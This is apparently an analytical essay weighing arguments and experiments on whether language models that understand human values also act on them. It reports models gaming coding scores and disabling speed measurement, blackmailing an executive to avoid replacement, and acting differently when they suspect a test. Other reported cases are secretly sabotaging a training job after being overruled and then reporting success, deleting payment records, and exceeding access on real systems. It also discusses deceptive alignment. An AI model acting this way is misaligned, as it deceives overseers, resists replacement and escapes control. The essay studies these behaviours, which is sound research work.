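A commenter, Max H, replied that "just a predictor" is only a reminder that a model outputs probabilities for the next fragment of text and a programmer decides what to do with them. Max H doubted that current models do anything much like human wanting, and attributed most of an agent's agency to the program that repeatedly calls the model. This is a weaker claim than the one Yudkowsky needs. If models don't yet have motives, their good behaviour is little evidence of how hard it is to instil good ones, but their lack of motives is no reason to think it is especially hard.

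Other commenters doubted that there is a sharp line between knowing human values and caring about them. When GPT-4 predicts what a helpful assistant would write, it also helps, because the prediction is the answer. Children seem to acquire morals partly by learning to predict how others will react and then letting those predictions guide them. One commenter found a more concrete link in how developers train chatbots. The model that learns to score answers starts as a copy of a pretrained language model, so it starts with what that model has learned about people. If it can tell help from flattery, human ratings can teach it to reward only help. Knowledge of human values can therefore improve the training signal, although a better signal doesn't guarantee that the trained model adopts the values behind it.

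Turner's question is just as awkward for an optimist who says that GPT-4 cares. Neither side can read a motive off fluent answers.

### Wentworth's perfect simulator

To explain what he took to be MIRI's view, the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagined a machine that answers moral questions well but contains nothing that could serve as a goal. It runs on an impossibly powerful computer and simulates the physics of the universe from an enormous number of starting conditions. It gives more weight to the simulations that match the data it receives and uses them to predict what comes next. Given a large body of text followed by a moral dilemma, it continues the text much as a person would.

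The machine has no concept of kindness or harm, only particles. Even with full access to its workings, finding human values inside it would be as hard as finding them in the physics of the real world. To aim an AI at human values, Wentworth argued, its builders need a concept inside the AI that matches the human one and that the rest of the system can treat as a target. His argument is that:

1. The simulator answers moral questions at least as well as GPT does.
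2. Building it would solve almost none of the hard part of alignment.
3. GPT's answers are therefore almost no evidence that the hard part is any easier.

He added that what people say about morality isn't the same as human values, and that a powerful system aimed at winning people's verbal approval would be deadly. He thought all of this applied equally to more modest targets, such as making an AI accept correction or not kill everyone.

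The example proves that good answers don't guarantee that a model contains a usable concept, but it doesn't prove the stronger conclusion that good answers are hardly evidence of one. The simulator can do without concepts only because it has unlimited computing power. A real network can't simulate every particle in a hospital, so it has to compress, and ideas such as "patient", "promise" and "pain" are efficient ways to compress human writing. Suppose a network of realistic size has a 90% chance of answering moral questions well if it contains roughly human concepts, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Good answers then multiply the odds that it contains them by 4.5, compared with 1 for the simulator.

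One pessimistic forecast is that an AI's concepts will resemble ours for parts of the natural world such as electrons, less so for actions, and least of all where they involve the AI's own workings. For example, an AI may have no notion of "easy to understand" if it has nothing like effort. If this forecast is right, a model could classify people's conduct well and still have no good concept of being honest about itself.

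Another commenter questioned the gap between answers and values, arguing that Wentworth must have some further information that tells him the two differ, and that an AI with enough data could have it too. The commenter added that people also start with crude values and refine them. This helps with the worry about what the AI knows, but the AI would also have to want to refine its values. Wentworth agreed that the right sort of evidence would come from inside the networks, such as Turner's work on redirecting a maze-solving network by altering its internal activity. He still expected such evidence to be weak, because he thinks AI will change character as it becomes more capable.

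### Does anything correct a wrong goal?

Yudkowsky explained why he expects an AI's knowledge to outrun its alignment in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster. When a system has a wrong belief, he wrote, reality "hits back" because its predictions fail, and training then repairs the fault. Reality doesn't hit back at a goal that fits the training cases but goes wrong on a wider range of cases. Bensinger later developed the point, in roughly these steps:

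1. A flaw in reasoning that spoils one subject usually spoils others, so training for almost any ability tends to correct it.
2. Caring less about people doesn't make a system worse at astrophysics or economics, so training for ability doesn't correct that.
3. Developers must therefore aim their training at the goal itself, and because human values are complex there is a lot to aim at.

On this argument, an AI learns what humans value as it becomes more generally capable, but that doesn't make it care about those values. Bensinger illustrated the difference with the world economy. Developers can get an AI to *know* the state of the economy by teaching it to reason and giving it a few basic facts, and it will find out the rest. They have no such shortcut for making it *value* one particular complicated state of the economy.

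A commenter called 1a3orn replied that reality corrects whatever the developers' scoring rule penalises. If good conduct makes up half of the training examples and half of every test, the scoring rule penalises a wrong preference as much as a false belief. This is a strong reply to the claim that nothing corrects preferences, because chatbot developers score conduct on a large scale.

Bensinger accepted that training applies some pressure, but doubted that it was the right kind. He imagined developers who want an AI to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi, and believes that making diamonds will serve that end, gets the same reward as one that wants diamonds. Getting better at one Atari game tends to help with others, but it doesn't make the AI care more about diamonds. Acquiring part of a goal doesn't help an AI acquire the rest either,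 so one that has come to like carbon atoms is under no extra pressure to want diamond in particular. He also noted that developers can't penalise an AI after it has destroyed the world.

1a3orn answered the point about half a goal by arguing that feedback becomes finer as training goes on. A model that has learned "don't lie", but not that it is acceptable to lie to Nazis, will score lower on those cases. A simulated walker likewise learns to stumble forward before it learns to walk cleanly. This argument seems right for differences that show up in behaviour. It doesn't help with the AI that wants digits of pi, because that AI behaves perfectly as long as doing so serves its purpose.

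The people who supply the corrections also make mistakes. In MIRI's list, Yudkowsky observed that human raters' errors are regular and predictable, so a system that learns to predict their ratings perfectly also learns the errors. More feedback of the same kind won't remove them. Better judges might, and a model that grasps human values could help them, for instance by pointing out flaws that a tired rater would miss.

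These replies narrow Bensinger's argument. Training does correct wrong goals, but only when they lead to conduct that the judge can see and recognises as bad. When several goals produce the same conduct in training, something other than this correction has to determine which one the system ends up with.

### What is simple for a machine that already knows a lot

One commenter in the debate proposed that how easily an AI can be made to care about a goal depends on the goal's simplicity, measured by the length of its description *given everything the AI already knows*. "Protect the patients in this ward" would take an enormous description in terms of atoms, but only a few words for a system that already has the concepts of patient and ward. This partly supports Barnett's position, because human values do become easier to specify as a model learns more about people.

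Unfortunately, other goals become easier to point to as well. If training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the data, and each extra bit of description halves a goal's chances, then for two goals A and B that fit the training data equally well

odds of A over B = 2^(length of B − length of A)

Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that a system adopts it. Before the system learns anything about the world, "act on human values" takes 1,000 bits to describe and "get high ratings" takes 990, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 against human values. If learning cuts the descriptions to 30 and 20 bits, both goals become much easier to describe, but the odds stay the same because the gap is still 10 bits. If learning cuts them to 30 and 35 bits instead, the odds become 32 to 1 in favour of human values. Knowledge therefore makes a system more likely to care about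 human values only if it shortens the description of that goal by more than it shortens the descriptions of rival goals.

A language model that knows human values might be easier to make care about them. People write about honesty and kindness constantly and hardly ever about the scoring rules of AI laboratories. But they also write a lot about people seeking approval and advantage, so those motives should be easy for a model to describe too.

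The number of competing goals also matters. An AI with almost any long-term aim has a reason to behave well during training and pursue its aim later, as the AI that wants digits of pi does. Alignment researchers call this deceptive alignment. If a thousand such aims are each just as simple as the intended goal, the odds are a thousand to one that training produces one of them. The commenter found some encouragement in language models, because their success suggests that "predict accurately" is a relatively simple goal, but was unsure whether it is simpler than a deceptive one.

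These calculations assume that training searches for the simplest goal overall. Real training starts from a particular point and moves in small steps, so the order in which a system learns things may matter. The blogger Scott Alexander gave an example in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*. A young child who is punished for stealing a cookie might learn either "never steal" or "don't steal if you'll get caught". Five-year-olds are bad at judging when they will get caught, so a child who follows the second rule keeps getting punished. The child settles on "never steal" and may never revise it, even after becoming clever enough to get away with theft.

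Yudkowsky's answer, which he called facile, was that the Soviets believed in this kind of conditioning and failed to produce a new kind of human. But children are born with instincts that conditioning has to overcome. A language model starts chatbot training with whatever it has absorbed from human text, so the Soviet failure is only weak evidence about language models.

If early habits do last, it helps that language models understand what people mean before they become skilled at deception. Developers can then reward good conduct while the model can do what people mean but would mostly fail if it tried to pretend until it was safe to stop. This is the best reason to think that understanding human values early makes a model more likely to care about them, and it depends on understanding coming before skill at deception, which the pessimists did not expect. The argument is also fragile, because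 the habit has to survive everything the model learns afterwards.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI's good conduct would last. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AIs will eventually be able to change themselves freely and will then fix whatever *they* regard as flaws. An AI that wants to be honest would strengthen its honesty, but one that merely has a habit of honesty might see the habit as an obstacle and remove it. Elsewhere on the site, they suggest that an AI with a few humanlike drives might keep a version of humanity edited to its taste, much as people might edit dangerous mosquitoes. The outcome therefore depends on which of its traits an AI endorses once it can change itself, and a model's present conduct is only indirect evidence about that.

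### What each argument predicts

Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book complain that it contains no theory that data could refute. That is partly fair. A deceptive AI would pass every test it recognised as a test, so no number of polite conversations can rule one out. But the arguments do lead to different expectations about what researchers should find when they tempt models, look inside them, or compare weaker models with stronger ones:

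| Argument | What researchers should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Pointer argument | Systems trained on a model's readable judgements behave better than systems trained on crude scores, even in tasks the training left out |
| Phone comparison | The benefit of a language-model judge fades once the system it judges becomes more capable than the judge |
| Reply to the phone comparison | The benefit lasts if the judge improves along with the system |
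| Goals in plain English | Rewording an agent's written goal changes its conduct in new situations, and its stored plans match what it does |
| Prediction versus preference | Newer models give better moral answers but break rules just as often when breaking them pays |
| Turner's challenge | Training that changes how a model answers also changes how it acts in unrelated tasks |
| Wentworth's simulator | Researchers find no compact concept of harm or honesty inside a model that they can use to redirect its behaviour |
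| "Reality hits back" | In unfamiliar situations, a model's skills hold up much better than its good conduct |
| 1a3orn's reply | With more feedback, misconduct shrinks to rarer and subtler cases, as factual errors do |
| Relative simplicity | When two goals earn the same reward in training, models tend to learn the simpler one, and extra knowledge alone does not favour the intended goal |
| Early habits | Good conduct learned before a model can deceive persists after it becomes able to |

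## What tests of language models show about knowing and acting

Since 2025, researchers have tested some predictions of the arguments about knowing and caring. The results can be scored against two simplified views. On the *linked* view, a model that can recognise good conduct will mostly behave well, or will do so after a little extra training. On the *separate* view, recognising good conduct does little to produce it, and developers must train good conduct separately for each kind of situation. The likelihood ratios below are based on rough probability judgements, and readers who disagree with one can substitute their own and recalculate.

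### How well models judge right and wrong

Chatbots have a good grasp of ordinary morality. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which people rated models' moral justifications and advice as comparable to or better than those of professional ethicists. In *A moral Turing test*, participants often couldn't tell whether a person or a model had written a justification, even though the models included GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Participants also agreed more with justifications they believed a person had written, whether or not one had.

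More detailed studies find that models share people's verdicts more than their reasons. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, gave a story about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing to five models and two groups of people, one of 125 and one of 742. The physician either stays silent or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked the physician's moral character across these versions in the same order as people did. But they described the whistleblowers as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. Giving the models the narratives and demographic profiles of the human samples hardly changed their ratings.

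For *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026) collected new verdicts and reasons from people and models on 500 cases from ETHICS, a standard collection of moral questions. They similarly found that the models' verdicts often matched the human majority, but that the models gave different weight to considerations such as harm, promise-keeping and desert, even when the verdicts agreed. This matters for using a model as a judge, because a model that agrees with people for different reasons will disagree with them in cases where those reasons support different verdicts.

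Models' answers can also depend on trivial details of a question's format. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgements. They concluded that the findings of earlier studies of models' morals, which had not accounted for such effects, do not hold.

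Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compared models with a nationally representative sample of people, using a questionnaire based on a theory that sorts moral intuitions into a few basic concerns. The models' answers differed from people's, and more capable models differed more. It's unclear whether this is bad news, because value competence means judging as a thoughtful person would, and thoughtful people also differ from the national average.

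All of this is about as likely under the linked view as under the separate view, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The studies matter here mainly because a model's bad conduct is evidence of a gap between knowing and caring only if the model knew the conduct was bad.

Most tests of moral judgement use familiar problems. People have written a great deal about whistleblowers and broken promises, and the ETHICS questions have been public for years, so the answers may be in a model's training text. These tests also compare one written answer with another. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites two recent studies that found a "value-action gap", in which models' decisions diverged from the moral positions they stated.

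### Cheating that a model can recognise

A programming exercise was a better test of knowledge in an unfamiliar case. The evaluation group METR gives models long software and research tasks and scores the results automatically. In 2025 it noticed more and more *reward hacking*, earning a high score by a route the designers did not intend. In one task, METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The program o3 wrote searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer, which the software had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled the synchronisation that the software used to measure speed, so the program seemed to run almost infinitely fast.

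METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that when o3 was asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. o3 is unlikely to have read a discussion of that exact trick, so it was probably applying a general understanding of what users want.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on one collection of software tasks, and in about 30% on a collection of AI research tasks where it could see the whole scoring function. On one of those research tasks, it eventually cheated in every run. METR also tried adding different instructions to one task, with 20 runs for each version. Telling o3 to solve the problem in the intended way made almost no difference, and neither did telling it not to cheat or not to reward hack. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that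 had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, with bonuses for high scores, and knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

Some of the cheating may have innocent explanations. On certain tasks, o3 consistently said that its shortcut was what the user wanted. It may have taken other tasks for a game in which finding loopholes is part of the challenge. METR also asked its question after o3 had made the plan, and a model might answer correctly when asked but not have considered the issue while working, which would reflect its attention more than its motives. But telling o3 not to cheat raises the issue in advance, and doing so barely reduced the cheating.

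A result like this has perhaps a 20% chance if the linked view is right and a 60% chance if the separate view is right, so it favours the separate view by 3 to 1. The ratio would be higher if METR's tasks didn't resemble the automatically scored exercises that developers use to train models. That training probably rewarded cheating, and even an optimist should expect trouble when developers reward the wrong behaviour.

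Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic went further by altering coding tests so that no honest solution could pass. According to NIST, the US standards agency, some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. If better understanding improved conduct, more capable models should have cheated less. But they are also better at finding ways to cheat, so the result favours the view that understanding and conduct are separate by less than 2 to 1. It is perhaps 50% likely if that view is right and 30% likely if it is wrong. The same habit from training probably produced METR's result too, so the two results are far from independent.

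Later falls in measured cheating may not mean that models cheat less. METR warned that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards cheating that the monitor misses, and OpenAI has found that this sometimes happens.

### What permission changes

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding exercises that it could pass by cheating, known as reward hacking. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers repeated the training with a statement that the cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but did not develop the wider misconduct.

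The shortcuts earned the same reward in both versions. The only difference was that they broke the rules in the first and followed them in the second. A model's understanding of whether an act is wrong can therefore affect its conduct well beyond that act, which counts against the view that models store moral knowledge without acting on it. In this case, however, the understanding made the model's conduct worse. A model that took forbidden shortcuts seems to have learned to be the sort of system that does forbidden things.

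The spread of misconduct favours the separate view by perhaps 2 to 1, because the model's grasp of right and wrong did nothing to contain it. The effect of permission favours the linked view by about the same amount, so the experiment as a whole barely changes the odds. It suggests that a model's moral knowledge helps developers when their rewards agree with it and can hurt them when the rewards don't.

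### Blackmail in an invented company

Reward hacking is mostly minor. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested whether models would do something seriously wrong by putting 16 leading models in charge of a fictional company's e-mail. In the best-known scenario, the model is told to promote American interests. It reads that an executive called Kyle will replace it that afternoon with a system that has different goals, and it also finds evidence that Kyle is having an affair. The researchers made blackmail look like the only way to stop him. For example, the rest of the board was out of reach, and colleagues had already tried to change his mind.

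Most of the models used blackmail in at least some runs. Over 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96%, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%, while Llama 4 Maverick never did with that version of the prompt. Many of them wrote that blackmail was wrong. Grok 3 Beta described the option as "risky and unethical" in its reasoning, then argued for it because of the threat and the lack of time.

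A second scenario offered the model a chance to leak confidential blueprints to a rival company. The results for Claude Opus 4 show how much depended on the pressure:

| Situation | Blackmail | Leaking blueprints |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting goal and threat of replacement | 96% | 96% |
| The same, with an instruction not to do it | 37% | 75% |
| Threat of replacement only | 86% | – |
| Conflicting goal only | – | 57% |
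| Neither | 0% | 0% |

When the models faced neither pressure, none of the 16 blackmailed anyone, and there was only one leak, by Llama 4 Maverick. Their knowledge of ethics was apparently enough to guide their actions when they had no pressure to act against it.

The wording of the goal also mattered. Opus 4 leaked the blueprints in 84% of runs when Anthropic gave it the goal of protecting individual autonomy, but in only 2% when the goal was to put ethical principles first. This is encouraging for people who hope to steer AI with goals in plain English, although adding a rule alongside a conflicting goal worked much less well.

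Anthropic had repeatedly rewritten the scenarios to make two of its own models misbehave, so the 96% figure doesn't show how often a deployed model would blackmail anyone. That rewriting explains less about the other companies' models, most of which misbehaved even though the scenarios weren't tailored to them. The chance of finding so many models willing to do what they called unethical is perhaps 60% if the separate view is right and 30% if the linked view is right, so the finding favors the separate view by 2 to 1.

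### Teaching the reasons

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Anthropic alignment researcher Jan Leike reported that agentic misalignment, including blackmail, fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and stayed there. He attributed this to simple measures, namely some examples of good conduct, prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for the model that scores answers.

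Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked out which measures made the difference. They started from models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models couldn't have read about it. They then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of text and measured how often each copy took the bait in three scenarios, about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

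| Extra training text | Average misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 cases in which an AI declines similar bait | 15% |
| Similar cases in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much text of that kind | about 1% |
| A far smaller set in which an AI advises *people* on their dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's written principles | 19% |

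Training on thousands of examples of the right action improved the model's behavior only modestly, while training on the reasons for those actions improved it far more. The most efficient training text was thoughtful advice to users who were wondering whether to break a rule or get around someone's oversight, and it included no examples of an AI facing temptation. After learning to give better advice, the model behaved better when it had to act for itself.

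This result is the best experimental evidence that knowing helps with caring. If the two are separate, practice at advising people should mainly make a model a better adviser, with perhaps a 20% chance that the practice would carry over to its own conduct. If they are linked, that chance might be 60%, so the result favours the linked view by 3 to 1.

The original models could already explain what was wrong with blackmail, but they blackmailed anyway until developers added the right training, so knowing wasn't enough. The extra training was small, about 3 million tokens (word fragments), which supports the weaker claim of the linked view, that a model with value competence needs only a little more training to act on it.

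In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which states the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled the constitution more accurately tended to blackmail less, but they may have been trained on more of the documents, which could have improved both. Models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?". Even Claude Opus 4.5 did this, which suggests that a model can learn Claude's character without fully adopting it.

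Kutasov and colleagues did not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in exercises that encourage it. This fits METR's findings. The blackmail seems to have come from a gap in Anthropic's safety training, which at that point consisted almost entirely of conversations and rarely covered models using tools. Moral knowledge could fill that gap because nothing in training had rewarded blackmail. Training does encourage reward hacking, however, and so far moral knowledge has done little to counter that.

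### Audits by other models

Blackmail is only one kind of misconduct, so Leike relied on automated audits for a broader measure. In these audits, one language model receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant for the dark web or a shutdown that the tested model can prevent only by harming people, and tries to make the tested model misbehave. Another model then judges the transcript. Leike called this measure very imperfect but the best available.

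By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better aligned than the Claude 4 models of May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time, and GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also reports that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, such as how well they follow their developers' written specifications. But it lists dishonesty and reward hacking among the problems nobody has fully solved.

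Scores were likely to rise on either view, since developers were working hard to raise them. The chance of a rise might be 80% if understanding helps and 50% if it doesn't, which favours the linked view by a ratio of 1.6. Part of that ratio counts the same evidence twice, because the fall in blackmail also contributes to the rise in scores.

Near-zero scores on the blackmail test can also be misleading. Kutasov and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios built to resemble the test. As a result, Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. Its near-zero score therefore mostly reflects training on similar scenarios. Anthropic did not train Opus 4.5 on those scenarios, so a score of zero from that model is much better evidence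 of good behavior in general.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it expects someone to be watching. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. It is especially important because the pessimists' oldest prediction is that an AI with bad goals would behave well while it was weak, and such an AI would pass any test it recognised.

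In the blackmail study, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Of 500 runs, it concluded that 64.8% were evaluations and 21.4% were real, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed in 6.5% of the runs it called evaluations and 55.1% of those it called real. A researcher who saw only the first group would have underestimated the blackmail rate in the second by a factor of more than eight. A model's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its behaviour, so these figures don't show what Opus 4 would do if it actually believed the deployment was real.

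The problem got worse with newer models. Willison quoted the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the report Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic declined to give full results for its blackmail and related tests because Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested, as Sonnet 4.5 had done. The company assumed that the model also noticed in many runs where it made no such remark, and did not trust the results to show how it would behave in real situations. Both models had been trained on similar scenarios.

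Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence for the linked view if the model may have recognized the test. Suppose a model does not resort to blackmail in a test designed to tempt it. If it believed the scenario was real, this result might have a 90% chance on the linked view and a 30% chance on the separate view, a likelihood ratio of 3. If it recognized the test, the result has about a 95% chance on both views, and the ratio is 1. If there is an even chance that it recognized the test, the probabilities average 92.5% and 62.5%, and the ratio is only about 1.5.

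Leike thinks models' awareness of being tested has played a fairly minor role in the improvement. Anthropic's researchers looked inside the models to estimate its effect, and traced much of Opus 4.5's awareness to one set of training data. When they removed that data, the model became both less aware of tests and less misaligned. If awareness had been producing the good scores, reducing it should have made them worse. This is a strong reply in Opus 4.5's case, but Leike said he couldn't speak for other companies' models.

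Bad conduct in a test can also mislead. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that models sometimes treat a blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and act like AIs in science fiction. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Play-acting can't explain all the bad conduct, though, because Opus 4 blackmailed most often when it had concluded that the situation was real.

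### Sabotage and fraud in summer 2026

Once developers had mostly fixed how models behaved in the original scenarios, researchers looked for new ones. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed newer models in simulated jobs. In one, a model helps run an AI company's research. Its colleagues are about to train away a second model's internal representations of its own inner states. The first model has already objected that this would remove the second model's ability to withdraw consent, but the project leader has heard the objection and decided to go ahead.

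In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the job openly would fail because the team would restart it. It planted a file of zeros where the training program would find it, so that the job ran normally but changed nothing, and then reported success. It admitted what it had done only when the leader asked pointed questions, and said it had hidden its actions to avoid detection.

Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs, 11 of them secretly. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one run, and the other ten models never did in their combined 200 runs. Open interference was common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 runs but told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 runs that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in 7 of those and in 4 of the other 8, which is too small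 a difference to show that its suspicions affected its behavior.

These failures differ from the blackmail because the models that interfered were acting on a moral concern that a thoughtful person might share. But they overrode colleagues who were entitled to decide, and Gemini also deceived them. Acting on human values includes being honest and respecting other people's authority.

Another scenario tests whether a model notices wrongdoing. GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing his company and has paid himself $35,000. In one run it sent investors a notice with a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, then deleted the record of the payment at Marcus's request. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board's minutes. In a second run it saw the problem early and refused to send the figure. In a third it sent the notice, found stronger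 evidence, alerted the lawyer and warned the investors, although Marcus had told it to stop. The model had the same general knowledge in all three runs, so whether it applied that knowledge depended on details of the run.

The researchers were looking for failures, so they were likely to find some on either view. Gemini's secret sabotage slightly favors the separate view, but the absence of secret sabotage in ten other models favors the linked view by about as much.

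### Real websites and real systems

Some of these doubts don't apply to incidents outside simulations, because nobody wrote the scenario to provoke misconduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is simulated is mistaken about the facts, so most of these cases are little evidence of whether models care about human values. The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out* reports one exception, in which Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it had recognised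 that its target was real.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This suggests such cases are rare, but most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to act this way. The rate was much higher in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. The evaluators had asked it to hack something and had switched off the usual safeguards, so the setting was unusually likely to elicit such behaviour.

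Milder cases occurred during more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their own browsing tool. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company calls most of this "persistence", meaning that when a restriction keeps Claude from finishing a task, it works around the restriction instead of stopping.

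In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it used the police form to report seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. This makes the case a weaker example of knowing disobedience than o3's cheating. Still, Haiku 4.5 could very probably have explained, if asked, why it is wrong to invent evidence in a murder case.

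A few incidents among so many transcripts are likely on either view. The pattern of working around restrictions is more informative, because a model that works around a barrier has usually detected it. This pattern might have an 80% chance of appearing if the separate view is right and a 50% chance if the linked view is right, a ratio of 1.6 in favour of the separate view. But this behaviour looks much like reward hacking carried over from training into ordinary work, so it partly repeats METR's evidence.

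Future records of this kind will be harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, and blocks the action. Such a system should reduce the number of completed incidents even if the models have not become more inclined to stop.

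## How proponents and critics revised their estimates after 2022

People who follow the experiments closely disagree about what they mean, and some have estimated the danger more than once. Two estimates from the same person help to show how much models' grasp of human values should count if both concern the same quantity and the person explains the change, but few pairs meet both conditions.

### Who changed their estimate, and why

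A dash below means that the table lacks a figure or a reason, not that the person never gave one.

| Person | What they estimated | Earlier | Later | Reason given | Was it value competence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Dalrymple | Human extinction caused by AI | 40–50%, before January 2026 | 5–8% in January 2026, then under 5% | Models have learned what it means to be good, among other reasons | Largely |
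| Evan Hubinger | Catastrophe from pretraining alone | 5–10%, early 2024 | 1–5%, late 2025 | Larger pretrained models still predict text and don't pursue goals | No |
| Liam Robins | Existential catastrophe from AI | 3.38%, 2025 | 17.42%, August 2026 | Mostly a new method of calculation | Slightly, and it raised the estimate |
| Joe Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5%, 2021 | More than 10%, May 2022 | – | Unlikely, as ChatGPT came later |
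| Dario Amodei | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | 10–25%, 2023 | 25%, 2025 | – | – |
| Paul Christiano | Loss of control to AI | 22%, April 2023 | "Meaningful risk" very soon, September 2026 | – | – |
| Nate Soares | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 69–77%, 2021 | No figure; the 2025 book says everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence | – | – |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Whether humanity survives superintelligence | Expected disaster, 2022 | Same book, same conclusion | Deep learning is opaque, which outweighs some good news from language models | A small part |
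| Jan Leike | Whether alignment is solvable | Optimistic, 2022 | More optimistic than ever, 2026 | Simple changes to training worked | Not directly |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Existential risk from misalignment | – | 7%, given enough political will | – | – |
| Matthew Barnett | How hard alignment is | – | Easier than MIRI had thought, 2023 | GPT-4's grasp of human values | Yes |

Several of these pairs of estimates are weak evidence of a change of mind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's first estimate, a 10–25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong". Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* gives his later estimate, a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The second figure is at the top of the first range and the wording differs, so he may not have changed his mind.

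Soares's figures can't be used to calculate how much his estimate changed. His 2021 calculations include the chance that nobody builds dangerous AI before 2070, whereas the title of his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional on somebody building it. Still, nothing suggests that language models made him less worried. He was still presenting the book's case in February 2026, when the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) hosted him for a talk in Austin.

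Christiano's recent statement, in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), concerns an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His 2023 figure had no such deadline, so he may have become more worried about timing without coming to think that alignment is harder.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalled that models trained heavily with reinforcement learning had made him "pretty nervous" earlier in 2025, enough to write a memo inside Anthropic. He later wrote that the memo "didn't age well". He became more optimistic because developers managed to correct how models behave, which is evidence about whether models can be made to care about human values rather than about how well they understand them.

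Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, told the publication Transformer that basic methods for supervising models smarter than their supervisors had worked better than he expected. But his 7% estimate assumes great effort on safety, so it isn't a forecast for the world as it is.

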